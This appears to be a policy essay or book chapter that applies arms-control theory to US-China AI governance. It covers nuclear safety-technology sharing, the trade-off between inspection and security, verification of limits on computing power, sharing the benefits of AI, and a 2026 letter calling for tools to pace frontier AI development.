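Money can make up for an unequal financial gain, but a state that fears domination will want something else. Technology is often more attractive to the recipient and more dangerous to the giver. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the others promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. Such sharing can help a country build weapons. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research before the treaty. A side payment therefore helps only if it is harder for the recipient to turn into power than the gain it offsets.

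### Knowledge that does not add power

Some knowledge makes a rival safer without making it stronger, such as the orbit of an asteroid or, for the most part, advice on protecting uranium from theft. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and safety that was eager to learn from the United States. China therefore probably learned more from their cooperation than the United States did. The United States could tolerate that because it would also suffer if terrorists stole Chinese nuclear material. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts on such threats from 2014 to 2020.

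This design keeps the rival's gain harmless, but it does not stop *k* from rising. The American and Chinese governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. By the time experts from both countries met there in July 2026, rivalry had derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), the American non-profit that co-hosted the meeting. Officials had become less willing to work with the other side, or to let voters see them doing it, even though guarding uranium had become no more useful for war.

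### Transferring safety technology

A state can go further and give its rival equipment or designs that prevent accidents. The usual example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities, so the United States also benefited from locks on Soviet weapons.

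In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of nuclear safety and security technology explains why the United States has sometimes shared it and sometimes refused. He compares US dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, and China and Pakistan around the 1990s. An American could explain an early permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, in general terms without revealing anything about a warhead. Later locks were part of the weapon's design, and making them work took practical know-how that scientists pass on by working side by side, so sharing them required trust between the two countries' scientists.

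American and Russian weapons laboratories built trust in the 1990s and worked together to guard Russian nuclear material. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories also grew, but they broke down in 1999 amid allegations of Chinese nuclear spying, and the United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan with guards and training but again withheld the locks. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

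If hostility alone explained these cases, the Soviet Union should have been the last country to get help. The fact that it wasn't is good evidence for Ding's view that the technology matters, but it is not decisive, because there are only four cases and the later refusals had other possible causes. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts help to Pakistan's weapons programme, and Washington had imposed sanctions on China after the Tiananmen killings.

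Safety is harder to separate from power in AI. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and also more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to argue that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer. But it warns against advancing China's AI in the process, and suggests that risk-management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work.

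Suppose an American method would cut the chance of a Chinese accident by 2 percentage points, and the accident would cause each country a loss of 1,000. Sharing the method would then be worth 20 to each country. If it also improves Chinese systems in a way worth 30 to China, the United States should share it only if *k* is below 0.67. But China might respond to safer systems by moving faster. If that shrank the risk reduction to half a percentage point, the United States would gain only 5 and should share only if *k* is below 0.17.

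### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Ceilings and pauses also need verification, so that each side can check that the other is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control, because whatever lets one state see that its rival is complying may also help it fight that rival.

Here is a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's argument, with invented numbers. B has promised not to build a new weapon. It would gain 30 by building one in secret, and would lose benefits worth 10 if A caught it. B therefore keeps its promise if A would catch it at least 75 per cent of the time, since 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The agreement is worth 15 to A, which will break it if it could gain more by using what its inspectors learn to attack B or to arm more effectively.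 Inspections must therefore not reveal enough to make that possible, which is the security requirement.

| Inspection | Chance that A catches B | A's gain from exploiting what it learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 40% | 0 | B cheats |
| Announced visits to declared sites | 60% | 5 | B cheats |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | 80% | 12 | Both comply |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 95% | 30 | A exploits what it learns |

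Only short-notice visits satisfy both requirements. If the declared sites also contained B's command bunkers, and those visits were worth 20 to A instead of 12, no level of inspection would work. The agreement could still work if better satellites caught 80 per cent of violations, because B would then comply without admitting inspectors. It could also work if cheating were worth only 5 to B, since a one-in-three chance of detection would then be enough.

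If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, the two sides could always add inspections until cheating stopped being worthwhile, so Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. Their argument modifies the institutionalists' case for monitoring, because monitoring may itself give the inspecting side a relative gain. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

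Their clearest evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The agency that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

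Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because nobody could hide one under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces. France wanted inspectors, but Britain feared that they would show both France and Britain's enemies how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The negotiators later agreed on a sensor outside the factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had objected to inspectors mainly because inspections would expose military incompetence. So the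 severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion, and new leaders can see it differently. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented. Negotiators who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also say that inspectors would endanger secrets.

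### AI research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint research on AI safety would make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They apply these four questions to four kinds of work.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
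| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | A jointly owned cluster of chips | One side uses it to build stronger AI |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests show a rival how to get more out of its own models |

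Verification methods and protocols seem easier for rivals to agree on. A verification method usually confirms a claim a developer has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about the system. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are more delicate because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they find can also help developers improve their models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products.

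American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers in the field, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

The United States would probably reveal more in joint work on verification, since much of it concerns chips that American companies design. The two sides would also have to check the finished tools for hidden flaws. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find problems. A more serious objection is that the easiest subjects may do little to reduce the danger. Agreeing on what counts as an incident will not stop a company from building an unsafe system. Verification research is more valuable because rivals cannot agree on serious limits until they can check compliance.

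### Limits on computing power

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. An AI model is more like a cyber weapon, because anyone can copy it onto a few disks. The chips that train the most advanced models are more like warships, because companies need many thousands of them, along with large buildings and a great deal of electricity.

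In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. AI chips fit that description fairly well, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend videos, and satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what it is computing.

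In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare the records from a sample of chips with what the developer had declared. The sample could be small. If 1 per cent of the chips had taken part in a banned training run, 300 chips chosen at random would include at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors might not have to enter a data centre if its owner brought the chips to them.

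Sampling works only if inspectors know where the chips are. China has obtained some through smuggling, rents others abroad and is building its own, so a complete list would be hard to compile. Bucknall and colleagues add that these methods are at an early stage and have to withstand physical tampering. Inspectors who enter a data centre may also learn how its security works, which would help a rival steal the models inside.

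An equal limit on computing power would favour China because the United States has more and better chips. A limit proportional to present holdings would favour the United States and could remind Beijing of the 5:5:3 naval ratio. Either limit would weaken as researchers learned to do more with the same amount of computing power. If the amount needed to build a dangerous system halves every year, a limit set at an eighth of today's amount would protect the world for only three years. The two governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would restart the argument about shares.

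### Sharing the benefits of AI

States may race less recklessly if coming second is less terrible. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could happen. With an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing from a rival's success. If the winner has promised the loser a third of the gains, the loser gets half as much as the winner, which is the same as an enmity of 0.5. In a race between two teams, when neither knows its own or its rival's capability, this change lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. When both teams know both capabilities, the chance falls from 67 per cent to 42 per cent.

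Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is a proposal of this kind, named after the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Its members would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and stop other countries from undercutting them. O'Keefe envisions the United States and its allies as the leaders, so the plan gives third countries a reason not to build their own advanced systems. It offers less to China, which wants to be a leader itself.

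The state that expects to come second gains more from benefit-sharing, and at present that is probably China. Both sides would have to verify that the winner was sharing the benefits, but a country with a decisive lead could stop and nobody could make it resume. Gorbachev had the same doubt about Reagan's promise to share missile defence.

Sharing earlier would be more believable. A jointly owned cluster of chips in a neutral country, for example, would give both sides something before anyone had won. But the weaker side could use what it learned there to catch up, which is the relative gain the stronger side wanted to avoid. Sharing medicines or cheap energy produced with AI's help would carry less of that risk, but would also do less to reassure a government that feared domination more than poverty.

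### Agreeing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. It was mainly about AI systems that do AI research, which could make development too fast for people to control.

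In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi endorses the letter and reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is easy to accept because neither country loses its position by preparing the tools.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies agree a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can risk slowing down alone. If each company would gladly slow down provided the others did, they are in a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reliable information about competitors is enough to solve it. Solving a Prisoner's Dilemma would also require some penalty for companies that carry on.

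A slowdown and a pause would also affect the two countries differently. Suppose American companies are six months of work ahead of Chinese ones. If everyone works at half speed, Chinese companies need a year to reach the current American level, so the lead doubles from six months to a year. If only the most advanced projects stop, Chinese companies catch up in six months. Washington should therefore prefer a slower pace for everyone, and Beijing should prefer a pause only at the frontier. They could compromise by slowing the leader more than the follower, but then they would be negotiating over how much of the American lead to give up.

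Beijing also has reason to wonder whether American companies want safety or a longer lead. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog that Anthropic had recently called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation is one way Chinese companies can catch up. Anthropic may be right that distillation strips out safeguards, but a Chinese official would notice that a crackdown would also keep China behind.

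A limit on pace would be harder to verify than a limit on training runs. Inspectors would have to know how much of a company's research its AI systems were doing, and that research uses the same chips and staff as ordinary business. Outside evaluators stationed inside AI companies could partly solve this problem by watching the work as it happened.

American evaluators could reassure Washington and rival American companies, but Beijing would have little reason to believe their reports. Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic could see the methods that China most wants to learn. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether each side is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep out the other side's spies, and the Iraqi inspections show how hard it is to keep spies out. Companies could make its job easier by having the evaluators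 check a few agreed measurements, such as the share of computing power going to automated research, rather than giving them full access to the laboratory. The missile negotiators did something similar when they replaced visits anywhere at any time with a sensor at a factory gate.
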